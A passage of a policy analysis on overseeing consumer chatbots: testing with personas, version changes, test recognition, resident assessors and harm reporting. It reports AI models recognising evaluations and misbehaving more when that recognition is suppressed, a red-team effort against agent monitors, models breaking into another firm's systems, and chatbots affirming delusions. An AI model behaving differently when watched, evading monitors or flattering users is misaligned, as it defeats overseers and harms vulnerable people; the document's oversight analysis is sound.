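Suppose that a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in a share *p* of conversations, and that each conversation is independent of the others. The chance that *n* conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs to bring this down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*.

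| Share of conversations that fail | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Small tests are enough to detect common failures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN posed as 13-year-olds planning violent attacks and collected 720 replies from ten chatbots, an average of 72 each, in 18 scenarios, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of the tests, and Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that DeepSeek ended a conversation about rifles by wishing the user "Happy (and safe) shooting!"

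Testers can easily miss rare failures that still affect many users. OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If each had just one conversation a week, a failure in one conversation per million would happen 1,000 times a week, but testers would need about three million conversations to be likely to see it at least once.

The formula also gives a minimum, and several features of chatbots raise the number:

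- **Length.** Common Sense Media (2025) found that chatbots gave appropriate answers in brief exchanges but that their guardrails weakened in longer conversations. If a failure appears only after 100 exchanges, 3,000 short conversations will never reveal it. The tester needs 3,000 long ones, or about 300,000 exchanges.
- **Memory.** When a chatbot remembers its user, conversations on the same account tend to go the same way, so each new one adds less information. A standard correction multiplies the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of conversations per account and *r* is the correlation between them. With ten conversations per account and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, and 3,000 conversations become about 8,400. Opening a fresh account each time avoids the correction, but then the tester misses everything that depends on weeks of history, as ChatGPT's parental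 alerts seem to.
- **Differences between users.** Suppose that a chatbot fails in one in ten conversations with people who have eating disorders, that these people account for 1% of conversations, and that it never fails with anyone else. The overall rate is 1 in 1,000, so a tester who imitates a cross-section of users needs about 3,000 conversations. One who imitates only people with eating disorders needs 29.

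This is a reason for using personas, but it also limits what their results mean. Replika's 15.2% is the rate in conversations that researchers steered towards danger, so it is weak evidence of how often an average user receives a harmful reply.

Rare failures are also hard to pick out with automated scoring. If a chatbot fails in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and the scorer wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, 3,000 conversations will yield about 3 real failures and 30 false alarms, and people would have to read all 33. Testers also need to repeat each prompt, since a chatbot that answers it badly one time in five will still give no bad answers in five attempts about a third of the time.

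### Versions that change after the test

A test result applies to the version tested, and operators seldom keep a version unchanged for long. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate put the same prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs to the new model and its predecessor. Harmful content appeared in 53% of GPT-5's responses and 43% of GPT-4's, according to the Center's slides, published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU programme on children's online safety. GPT-5 invited the user to continue the conversation in 99% of its replies, compared with 9% for the older model. The Center plans to test GPT-6 too, according to notes published by the same programme, but by November 2026 Mock and colleagues were already reporting results for GPT-6.1.

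Companies can use this turnover as a defence. When Common Sense Media published its 2025 tests, a Meta spokesperson replied that they came before important safety updates, according to Education Week (2025). That may well have been true, but outsiders could no longer test the old chatbot to measure the improvement. Sometimes a product becomes unavailable during testing. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) describes a test of five AI therapy apps, two of which, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores before the testers finished.

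Two users may have different versions of a chatbot on the same day. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens gradually, and the Youth AI Safety Institute had to confirm that its accounts had the new mode before repeating its prompts. An inspector could reduce this problem by running a fixed set of conversations every week and recording the date, the account settings and any visible version name. A sudden change in the results would show roughly when an update took effect. The inspector should keep the exact prompts secret, because an operator that knows them can fix the answers to those prompts without fixing much else. Mock and colleagues withhold their full scenarios because some contain requests for suicide methods, which also makes their test harder to game.

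### Terms of service and age checks

Operators' terms commonly forbid false registration details and automated use, so an operator can close a tester's account or threaten to sue. Criminal charges are less likely in the United States. Juneja and Lomidze cite *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case about researchers who wanted to open fake accounts to look for discrimination. The federal court held that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the main federal law against hacking. In 2022 the Justice Department also told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Neither decision prevents a civil suit. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend safe harbours, meaning legal protection for good-faith researchers and auditors who follow established practices. An authority with a statutory power to use cover identities would not need permission under the operator's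 terms.

Age checks will make the adult version of a chatbot harder to test secretly than the child's version. California and New York generally make operators treat users of unknown age as children, so testers can get the child's version by declining to prove their age. To get the adult version, they may have to show an identity document, which would reveal who is testing.

Testing whether an age check works is harder still. Over a week, the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, dropping hints about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched the accounts to its teenage mode, even after the testers wrote that they were 13 and it acknowledged their age. This is a failure, but it may not show how the system treats real children. OpenAI's method also uses the account's age, times of activity and patterns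 of use, and testers may look like adults on all of these. FDA has long handled a similar problem in tobacco shops by sending in supervised teenagers to try to buy cigarettes. Supervised teenagers could likewise try to get through a chatbot's sign-up page, and adult testers could take over before the risky conversation began.

### Chatbots that recognise a test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that up to 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests. The software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which does not move when a car is on rollers in a laboratory. It turned the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on the road with portable instruments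 on board.

A chatbot operator could cheat in the same way, by identifying likely testers from their network addresses or payment cards and sending them to a more cautious version. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Uber had done something similar, identifying officials who were trying to catch its drivers and showing them a version of the app with fake cars. The persona tests described above do not show that any chatbot operator has done this, but they were not designed to detect it.

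A model may also recognise a test even if nobody designed it to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. If one were picked at random from each group, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Anthropic reported the same year that, in one set of automated safety tests, about 13% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's transcripts included a remark by the model that it might be in a test. When its researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Current models are more capable and probably better at spotting a test. But these experiments covered many kinds of task, so the figures do not measure how often a model would recognise a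 test in which the user poses as a distressed teenager.

Deliberate cheating and unintended recognition of tests need different remedies. Cheating leaves traces inside the company, such as a rule that sends certain accounts to another version, which a whistleblower or an inspector with a right to records could find. Unintended recognition involves no such rule, and the operator may not know about it. Testers can make it less likely by writing more realistic conversations. In Mock and colleagues' study, clinicians judged the simulated teenager "very realistic" in 7 of 12 ratings and "mostly realistic" in the other 5. But no teenagers checked the messages, and a model might detect patterns that clinicians miss.

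The closest equivalent to the Volkswagen road test is to compare test conversations with real ones. If a chatbot names a hotline in 80% of test conversations about self-harm but in only 40% of similar conversations in the operator's logs, the test is misleading, whatever the reason. Until someone makes such comparisons, bad results from persona tests deserve more trust than good ones. A chatbot that detects a test will usually behave better than normal, so the test is unlikely to have caused the failures that testers see.

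### From test accounts to resident assessors

Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and public products. More access would let assessors find other kinds of problem:

| Access | What assessors could find | What they would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Common bad replies, weak age checks, parental alerts that fail | Causes, rare failures, earlier versions |
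| The model and its settings | The effects of memory, long use and changed instructions, over many fast repeats | Whether the public product uses the same settings |
| Company records | What staff knew, which tests a version failed and who approved its release | Anything that staff did not write down |
| Preserved versions | Whether an old version repeats a harmful reply and whether the correction works | How many users received such replies |
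| A permanent place inside the company | Special treatment of testers, and risky changes before release | Anything outside the agreed scope |

Records and preserved versions would be most useful after a death. The transcript, the only one of these records that California requires operators to keep, shows what the chatbot wrote. An assessor who also had the version and settings from that day could run the conversation 1,000 times to learn whether the reply was rare or typical. The company's test results could show whether anyone had seen the problem before.

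The last row of the table describes something like the inspectors who work in American slaughterhouses. Charnock and colleagues cite the meat inspection law as one precedent for "embedded assessments", in which independent evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee to a company's systems, staff and documents. They focus mainly on how developers use AI inside their own companies. A version for consumer chatbots would instead examine how staff tune the chatbot's personality, set its filters and respond to complaints. An assessor who attended release meetings could learn, for instance, that managers released a new version even though it kept users talking longer and did worse on self-harm.

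Companies have so far hosted two short assessments of this kind. In March 2026 one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the systems that monitor its AI agents, and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's models had broken into another firm's systems. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, which suggests that even investigators working on site may need a separate right of access to preserved versions of models. The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host more assessments, and Anthropic's chief executive has committed to a continuing arrangement.

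Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months, with companies having only a narrow right to remove sensitive information. They acknowledge that evaluators could expose trade secrets, create legal trouble for the companies hosting them and slow other work. Evaluating consumer chatbots could also compromise the privacy of users, who have not agreed to let an outsider read their conversations. Evaluators could do much of the work with summaries and test results, and read individual conversations only under stricter rules.

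A resident assessor would also lack the slaughterhouse inspector's power to stop production. Evaluators under contract can complain to a senior manager or the board, and Charnock and colleagues propose that they take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body. A chatbot assessor would need the right to delay a release and, as the Boar's Head outbreak showed, a rule for when to use it.

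Resident assessors make most sense at the few companies with the largest chatbots. A companion app with 20 employees and a rented model has little for a resident to watch, and test accounts and a right to demand records would probably reveal most of what matters. At any company, assessors who work inside also depend partly on what the company chooses to show them. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits and say that only the highest can rule out serious deception by the company, but they do not think the top two are feasible yet. A tester with an ordinary account does not have to trust the company, so resident assessors should have colleagues outside who repeat the same conversations from secret accounts. If those accounts regularly receive worse replies than the assessors get at the office, the assessors will know to look for the cause.

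## Reports of harm from users, doctors and companies

Regulators can use test accounts to see what a chatbot writes, but to learn whether it harms real users, they depend largely on reports from users, their families, their doctors and the companies. Drug regulators have learned how to find patterns in such reports and how those patterns can mislead.

### Finding a signal

Because reports alone cannot give the rate of a harm, analysts compare reports with other reports. A standard measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). It takes the share of one product's reports that mention a particular harm and divides it by the same share for all other products:

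PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

For chatbots and psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions, the letters stand for these numbers:

| | Reports that mention psychosis | Reports that do not |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot under study | a | b |
| All other chatbots | c | d |

In an invented example, a regulator holds 200 reports on one chatbot, 30 of which mention psychosis, and 1,800 reports on all other chatbots, 60 of which mention it. The shares are 15% and 3.3%, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 4.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the same share of reports mentioned psychosis for this chatbot as for the others. Evans, Waller and Davis, who described the method in 2001, looked for a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a statistical test result that would be unlikely by chance. The example easily meets all three criteria, and the 95% confidence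 interval for its ratio is about 3.0 to 6.8.

Under-reporting does not necessarily distort this calculation. If people report only one in twenty harms of every kind, for every chatbot, all four numbers shrink together and the ratio stays at 4.5. The ratio becomes misleading when one number changes by itself. Suppose that a newspaper links the chatbot to psychosis, and 30 people who would not otherwise have reported harm send in reports. The chatbot now has 60 psychosis reports out of 230, or 26%, and the PRR rises to about 7.8 although nobody else has fallen ill. The new confidence interval, about 5.6 to 10.9, excludes the old ratio because such intervals account for chance but not for the effect of publicity on reporting.

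Publicity can also hide a signal. If the newspaper had written about a larger rival instead, and 200 of the rival's users had reported psychosis, the share for all other chatbots would have risen to 13%. The first chatbot's ratio would have dropped to about 1.2, although its users were no safer. ChatGPT has so many users that its reports could easily distort the comparison for every small companion app. If every chatbot caused psychosis equally often, every ratio would be close to 1, so analysts would also need to compare chatbots with other products, such as social media, and each version of a chatbot with the one before.

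### What drug reports catch and miss

Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in 2006 and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. In half of the studies, at least 94% of the adverse reactions researchers found by other means had never reached the reporting system. Even severe reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Doctors had reported 4% of them. Reporting can be much better where staff make a habit of it. In a study at one Australian centre, reports existed for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

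A later paper, *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022), measured underreporting by comparing spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the adverse reactions a planned study found per 10,000 doses used. A regulator could do the same for chatbots, using hours of use in place of doses, if operators disclosed those hours.

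According to *Pharmacovigilance Insights into Ibuprofen's Neuropsychiatric Safety*, the main reasons people don't report drug reactions are that they don't know about the reporting system, find it hard to use, think the reaction is minor or fear the consequences. Most of these reasons probably apply more strongly to chatbots. Someone who believes a chatbot has chosen them for a mission is unlikely to report it as a faulty product. A family may never see the conversations that came before a death.

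Drugs tend to attract more reports when they are new, which researchers call the Weber effect, and news coverage or a change in the law can also increase reporting. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, which covers 20,854 German reports, concludes that nobody can separate the effects of these influences. New chatbot versions come out so often that almost every report would concern a new product.

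Spontaneous reports could not settle whether the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx from 1999, caused heart attacks. Many of its users were older people with arthritis, in whom a heart attack does not look unusual. The maker withdrew the drug in 2004 after a randomised trial of about 2,600 people, in which 46 people taking the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 taking a placebo.

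Reports worked better for detecting myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026), doctors first noticed it in their own patients and described it in case reports. Researchers then searched the American database of vaccine reports and found that the extra risk fell mainly on younger men. Dai and colleagues think an analysis by age and sex from the start would have revealed this sooner.

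Some chatbot harms, like myocarditis, are distinctive enough that a cluster of reports would stand out. One example is a delusion that a chatbot is conscious and in love with the patient. Suicide is more like heart attacks, because many cases would occur anyway. If ChatGPT's billion weekly users died by suicide at the world average rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year, roughly 90,000 would die each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Reports that a person used a chatbot and later died by suicide are therefore weak evidence that the chatbot contributed, unless they also describe the conversations.

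### What lawsuits allege

Lawsuits have produced some of the most detailed public accounts of harm linked to chatbots. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' psychological decline. The cases arise from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, an organisation that represents plaintiffs. The court's finding that the cases share questions of law and fact is procedural and does not settle whether ChatGPT harmed anyone.

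*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 complaints filed on 13 and 14 October: eight by state attorneys general, four by private plaintiffs over personal harm, and a proposed class action over children's data. One of the private suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law. Florida had already sued in June and British Columbia in September. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports dozens of private suits. OpenAI replied to the states that no system can be perfect and that it has built protections for young users that many rivals lack.

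The number of suits is a poor guide to the number of people harmed. The eight states share the same lawyers, and their complaints contain large identical passages, so a regulator should not treat them as eight independent observations. Lawyers also choose when to file. Four of the cases listed in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) have nearly consecutive Los Angeles case numbers, which suggests that lawyers filed them together. A sudden rise in suits may therefore reflect separate events spread over the preceding months or years.

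Lawsuits are a selective record of harm in other ways too. Lawyers prefer cases in which the injury is grave, the transcript survives and the defendant can pay. Someone who lost sleep, friends and a job because of a small companion app will probably never sue. Suits can also end before a court establishes the facts. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI has settled, and that courts have rejected attempts to defend chatbots under Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what users post. If that defence keeps failing, more people will sue even if chatbots harm no more users than before.

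Lawsuits can provide more evidence than other reports because plaintiffs can use the court to obtain internal documents and complete logs, which doctors and journalists usually cannot get.

### Case reports and support groups

Doctors' case reports are stronger evidence of a patient's condition, because a clinician examined the patient, but few exist. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, began with 3,137 articles and kept 119 that dealt with harm to mental health, only seven of which focused on psychosis. They warn that press stories and lawsuits neither represent the population nor establish a cause.

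In a clinical report, doctors can also weigh the chatbot's role against other explanations. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose chatbot had validated delusional beliefs. The clinicians saw the chatbot as one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour, mental state and willingness to accept treatment, but not as the primary cause. A family member who had seen only the transcript might have blamed the chatbot alone.

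*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) looked for patterns across published cases and press reports. Most cases involve delusions, and few involve hallucinations. People come to believe that they have uncovered hidden truths, that the AI is conscious or godlike, or that it returns their love. Typically they begin with everyday questions, and the chatbot then affirms their unusual ideas a little more each time. These patterns are useful for deciding which questions to put on a report form, but they don't show how common the problem is, because dramatic cases are more likely to reach journalists and journals, and most published cases come from rich, English-speaking countries.

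By March 2026, the Human Line Project, a support group for people who have had delusional episodes involving chatbots, had gathered stories from 22 countries, including 15 suicides, 90 hospital stays and six arrests, according to a Guardian article quoted by Irish Tech News. Reiter writes in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that some of the stories come from the people affected and others from the press. The total therefore overlaps with other sources to an unknown extent, and nobody outside the group has checked how each case was diagnosed.

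The Pulitzer Center reports that a man named Jim went through a mental health crisis while talking to the chatbot Grok. He learned of the group months later from an article about its founder, and without that article his case might not have been reported. Publicity brings in reports of both genuine and doubtful cases, so a regulator cannot tell from the total how much the number of actual cases has risen.

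### What incident databases count

Two public databases collect AI incidents of every kind. The AI Incident Database takes submissions and has editors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds news articles automatically and uses AI to classify them. An entry in the monitor can cover a dozen patients or no new ones. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Wave of Psychosis and Mental Health Crises* (2025) rests on press reports about a San Francisco psychiatrist who had seen 12 patients in hospital. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025) includes a general Chinese-language newspaper article about the risk. The monitor labelled it an incident because it mentioned actual harm.

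*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examined both databases' records of American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| Of these, individual cases | 2 | 6 |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases, without duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 |

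The OECD's 77 entries for 2025 covered only three cases. The AI Incident Database had fewer duplicates, but three of its 12 entries described safety tests and three others were general stories. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many instances of harm the entries represented. The estimate rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, and two of the general stories account for nearly all of the increase.

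Mengesha and colleagues therefore separately estimated how the harm had changed. They began with OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this share to their estimate of American users of all chatbots, which grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. This gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the chatbot replied badly: 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. By this estimate, the chatbot replied badly in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

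Harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell by more than 40%. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "Mitigating". Their four categories separate products that have become more dangerous from products that more people use:

| | More people exposed | Fewer people exposed |
|---|---|---|
| More harm per use | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Less harm per use | Mitigating | Receding |

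The distinction is valuable because a raw count would have suggested that chatbots had become more dangerous. But the result depends heavily on one company, OpenAI, which supplied both the share of users at risk and the improvement in replies. Mengesha and colleagues applied these figures to chatbots whose operators had published nothing comparable. OpenAI had also tested its models on especially difficult conversations, so the number of bad replies may be too high in both years. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of two, "Mitigating" received 58.6% of the weight, "Escalating" received 9.8%, and the remaining 31.6% fell into neither. This moderately supports an improvement, but it does not replace reports of what happened to the users.

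### Four proposals for something better

Bommasani and colleagues propose requiring developers to report certain events to government and letting users report voluntarily. They advise starting with a short, tightly defined list of harms, because overly broad systems elsewhere have made useful reports hard to find, and expanding the list as officials learn more. The agency that receives a report would share it with whichever regulators have the expertise to act. They also suggest that developers who test thoroughly before release and publish a summary could be exempt from some mandatory reporting. This exemption would suit chatbots poorly, because tests are bad at finding the rare failures and slow-building harms that reports are meant to catch.

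Dai and colleagues rely less on companies and more on the people affected. In their "aggregated individual reporting", anyone who has had a bad experience can report it, the organiser combines reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. They contrast two American systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must answer, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from the complaints as a whole. Officials who run the vaccine database look for harms that are reported unusually often, and have found several that way.

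Dai and colleagues see an informal version of a reporting system in what happened in April 2025, when users of X, formerly Twitter, complained that an update had made ChatGPT flatter them and endorse dangerous ideas. Likes and reposts showed how many people agreed, and OpenAI reversed the update within about a week. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives whose spiritual delusions had grown over weeks of use, but their accounts prompted no comparable response. The delusions were harder to fix, but Dai and colleagues suspect that the response was also weaker because the separate personal stories did not form a visible pattern. Social media works best for reporting faults that everyone encounters and that make a funny screenshot, and many of the worst faults don't fit that description.

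Au Yeung and colleagues would extend Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which already has a page for reporting problems with software and AI used as medical devices. Doctors would ask patients about chatbot use as routinely as they ask about drugs, and regulators would check that companies fixed the problems reported. *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment* reports how British experts would adapt the Yellow Card to digital mental health tools that count as medical devices. They agreed on more specific categories (such as suicidal thoughts and threats to others), less stigmatising wording, and a campaign to tell patients that the scheme exists. The main obstacle is that most companion chatbots are not medical devices, so the medicines regulator could collect reports about them but might have no legal power to act.

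| Proposal | Who reports | Who collects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | Developers must, users may | A government agency | Developers may not look for harm |
| Dai and colleagues | Anyone affected | The operator, a client or an outside body | Operators can ignore the results, and outside bodies run out of money |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Nobody new; analysts use public data | Any analyst | Depends on what companies and the press publish |
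| Au Yeung and colleagues | Doctors, patients and families | The medicines regulator | Little power over companions |

These proposals mostly complement each other. The Yellow Card has the clinical detail that company reports would lack, a reporting duty on operators would supply the chatbot's version and logs, and the method of Mengesha and colleagues could be used to find trends in the results. Dai and colleagues add a statistical warning about repeated checks. A regulator that checked 20 chatbots for ten harms every week, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate, could expect about ten false alarms a week. It would need a method designed for repeated checks, or its staff would soon stop taking signals seriously.

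### A usable report form

European reports of harm from drugs often lack the patient's medical history, the dose or the length of use, and analysts can rarely recover these details later. A form for reporting harm from chatbots could ask for comparable details at the outset.

| Field | What to record | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot and version | Product, exact model version, dates of the conversations | The reporter names the product; the operator adds the version |
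| Settings | Age mode, memory, persona, the user's own instructions, parental controls | The operator |
| Pattern of use | Weeks of use, hours a day, use at night, emotional attachment | The user, family or doctor |
| Event | Type of harm, when it began, a description in the reporter's words | The reporter |
| Outcome | Recovery, continuing illness, hospital stay, lasting disability or death; any change when use stopped | The reporter or doctor |
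| Prior illness and other causes | Earlier mental illness, medicines, drugs, lost sleep, recent bereavement | The user or doctor |
| Conversation excerpt | The relevant passages, with some from earlier weeks | The user, with separate consent |
| Route | Relationship to the user, how the reporter heard of the form, any lawsuit or press story | The reporter |

Reporters should have to provide only four items: an affected person, a reporter whom officials can contact, a named chatbot and an event. These match the minimum for a drug report. The model version should be optional because some reporters, such as a recently bereaved parent, may not know what it is.

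The model version is the field that analysts would miss most if a report left it out. The operator could provide a button that creates a code for the conversation, which the user copies into the report form. Pressing the button would also oblige the operator to preserve the model version and settings. For reports without a code, the regulator would, if the reporter agrees, send the operator the dates and account name and ask for the missing details.

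The transcript excerpt needs separate consent, and a report should still be valid if consent is refused. If the user has died, their legal representative could decide. Staff should remove the names of other people, who have not consented. A single page of transcript is seldom enough. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk usually develops over days or weeks, sometimes without any single message looking unsafe. The form might therefore ask for a passage from the beginning, one from when the user's ideas or mood began to change, and one from just before the crisis.

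Transcripts are also easy to edit. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that operators either sign a chatbot's replies cryptographically, so that an investigator could check that nobody had altered them, or keep secure logs like an aircraft's flight recorder. Either would help investigators spot fabricated conversations sent in by a campaign group or a competitor, though secure logs would preserve a lot of sensitive material.

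Questions about prior illness help analysts separate a chatbot that made an existing condition worse from one that may have helped to start it. A prior illness should not be a reason to dismiss the report. An allergy does not make a drug reaction the patient's fault, and a chatbot that harms only people with bipolar disorder still has a dangerous defect. An empty medical history would not prove that the chatbot caused the harm, either. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes hospital records in which 61% of the patients in such cases were in their first episode of psychosis, but every psychotic illness has a first episode, whether or not the patient used a chatbot.

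The last row of the form helps analysts check how publicity affects the PRR. If they know which reports came from people who had just read about a lawsuit, they can calculate the ratio with and without those reports. In the invented example, removing the 30 reports that followed the newspaper story would bring the ratio back to 4.5. This would be a check on the result, not a correction, because some of those 30 people may well have suffered the harm they described. The row also helps staff merge duplicate reports when a mother, a psychiatrist and a lawyer all report the same patient.

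### Who should report, and when

Users, families and doctors should be free to report any suspected harm without proving its cause. Requiring doctors to report would probably achieve little. Bommasani and colleagues cite low compliance even with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions, and doctors who have never asked their patients about chatbots would have no harms to report.

Operators are different, because they hold the evidence and profit from the product. But the threshold for them needs care. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% amounted to about 1.2 million people a week in 2025. If it had sent a separate report on each of them, the regulator would have received about as many in two weeks as FDA's drug database does in a year, nearly all with no known outcome. A sensible rule would separate conversations that look worrying from people who came to harm:

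| What the operator knows | What it reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A fault that could seriously harm other users now | The fault, the versions affected and any action taken | 24 hours |
| A user's death, where the conversations bear on it | An individual report | 10 days |
| A suicide attempt, hospital stay or serious violence, where the conversations bear on it | An individual report | 15 days |
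| Other complaints of harm | Totals by type and version | Every three months |
| Conversations that its systems flag, with no known outcome | Totals, with an explanation of how the systems flag them | Every three months |

The deadlines follow the American rule for household goods and the EU's code for the largest AI models. They should run from the time anyone at the company learns of the event from a complaint, a lawsuit, a news story or a police request. An operator that rents its model should send a copy of the report to the company that built the model, because other apps that use the model may have the same fault.

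The phrase "where the conversations bear on it" excludes the thousands of users who die after chatbot conversations unrelated to their deaths, such as requests for recipes. A conversation would qualify if it touched on the harm, the beliefs behind it or the user's distress. As with medicines, the company should not decide whether its product caused the harm, because it could attribute almost every suicide to an earlier illness. This threshold would still miss someone who slowly withdrew from friends and never mentioned it, but surveys or long-term studies would detect that kind of harm better than individual reports. The decision to alert a parent or the police about a user in danger is separate, because it has a different purpose and must be made much faster.

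### If companies flood or starve the system

The most serious practical objection is that companies would defeat such a system by reporting far too much or almost nothing. A company could hide a warning sign by flooding the system with trivial reports, even if every report were true. In the invented example, an operator that added 300 trivial reports about its own chatbot would have 30 psychosis reports out of 500, or 6%, and its PRR would fall from 4.5 to 1.8, below the usual threshold. Analysts can guard against this by calculating the ratio only among serious events and by separating company reports from those of doctors and the public. Bommasani and colleagues' short initial list of harms would also help prevent this.

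Companies can easily underreport harm, and are more likely to do so while dozens of lawsuits are pending. A company can interpret the reporting threshold narrowly, or avoid asking what happened to a user who suddenly stopped writing. Under drug safety rules, a report is not an admission of fault, and the same rule would help with chatbots. American aviation gives people who report more protection. NASA collects safety reports in confidence on behalf of the aviation regulator, so they have less to fear from the regulator. This confidentiality suits an employee who has noticed a problem, but it would suit the company operating a chatbot less well, because parents choosing an app have a strong claim to know about deaths linked to it.

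A regulator with two independent sources can also estimate how much a company leaves out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an operator reports 40 hospital stays, doctors report 50 involving the same chatbot, and 10 patients appear on both lists. The operator has reported 10 of the doctors' 50 patients, or 20%. If that share holds generally, its 40 reports represent about 200 hospital stays. Ecologists use this method to count fish. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, but they probably are not, since a dramatic case is more likely to appear on both. The true total would then be above 200, and the operator would have left out even more than estimated. An inspector could follow up by comparing the company's complaint files with the reports it sent to the regulator.

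The regulator must also act on the reports. It could announce in advance that it will demand logs within a week if three similar deaths involve one version, and that it will study records from a known population if the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) for any serious harm exceeds 2. Thresholds like these would sometimes trigger an investigation that finds nothing, but that is better than letting reports accumulate for years until a journalist or an academic finds the pattern, as happens with many complaint databases.

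## What companies' conversation logs and patient records can show

A regulator cannot calculate the rate of a harm from spontaneous reports, because they do not show how many people were exposed. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. A sixfold rise in harm over that period could therefore have come from growth alone. To learn whether the chatbot caused the harm, a regulator also needs the rate among similar people who used it less or not at all. Operators' logs show who used a chatbot and what they wrote, and health records show who fell ill, but hardly anyone has both for the same people.

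### How FDA calculates rates for medicines

Active surveillance is a planned search of records covering a known population, so analysts can calculate rates. In 2007 Congress ordered FDA to build such a system for medicines. The resulting system, Sentinel, relies mainly on health insurance claims. In April 2024 it covered 128.7 million people enrolled at the time, according to Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025).

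Each insurer or health system keeps its own records rather than sending them to a central FDA database. It converts them to a common format and runs software that checks more than 900 features of the data for errors. The operations centre then writes one program that each partner runs behind its own firewall, as PopMedNet's *Sentinel Summary Tables* explains for the system's routine counts. The centre combines the results.

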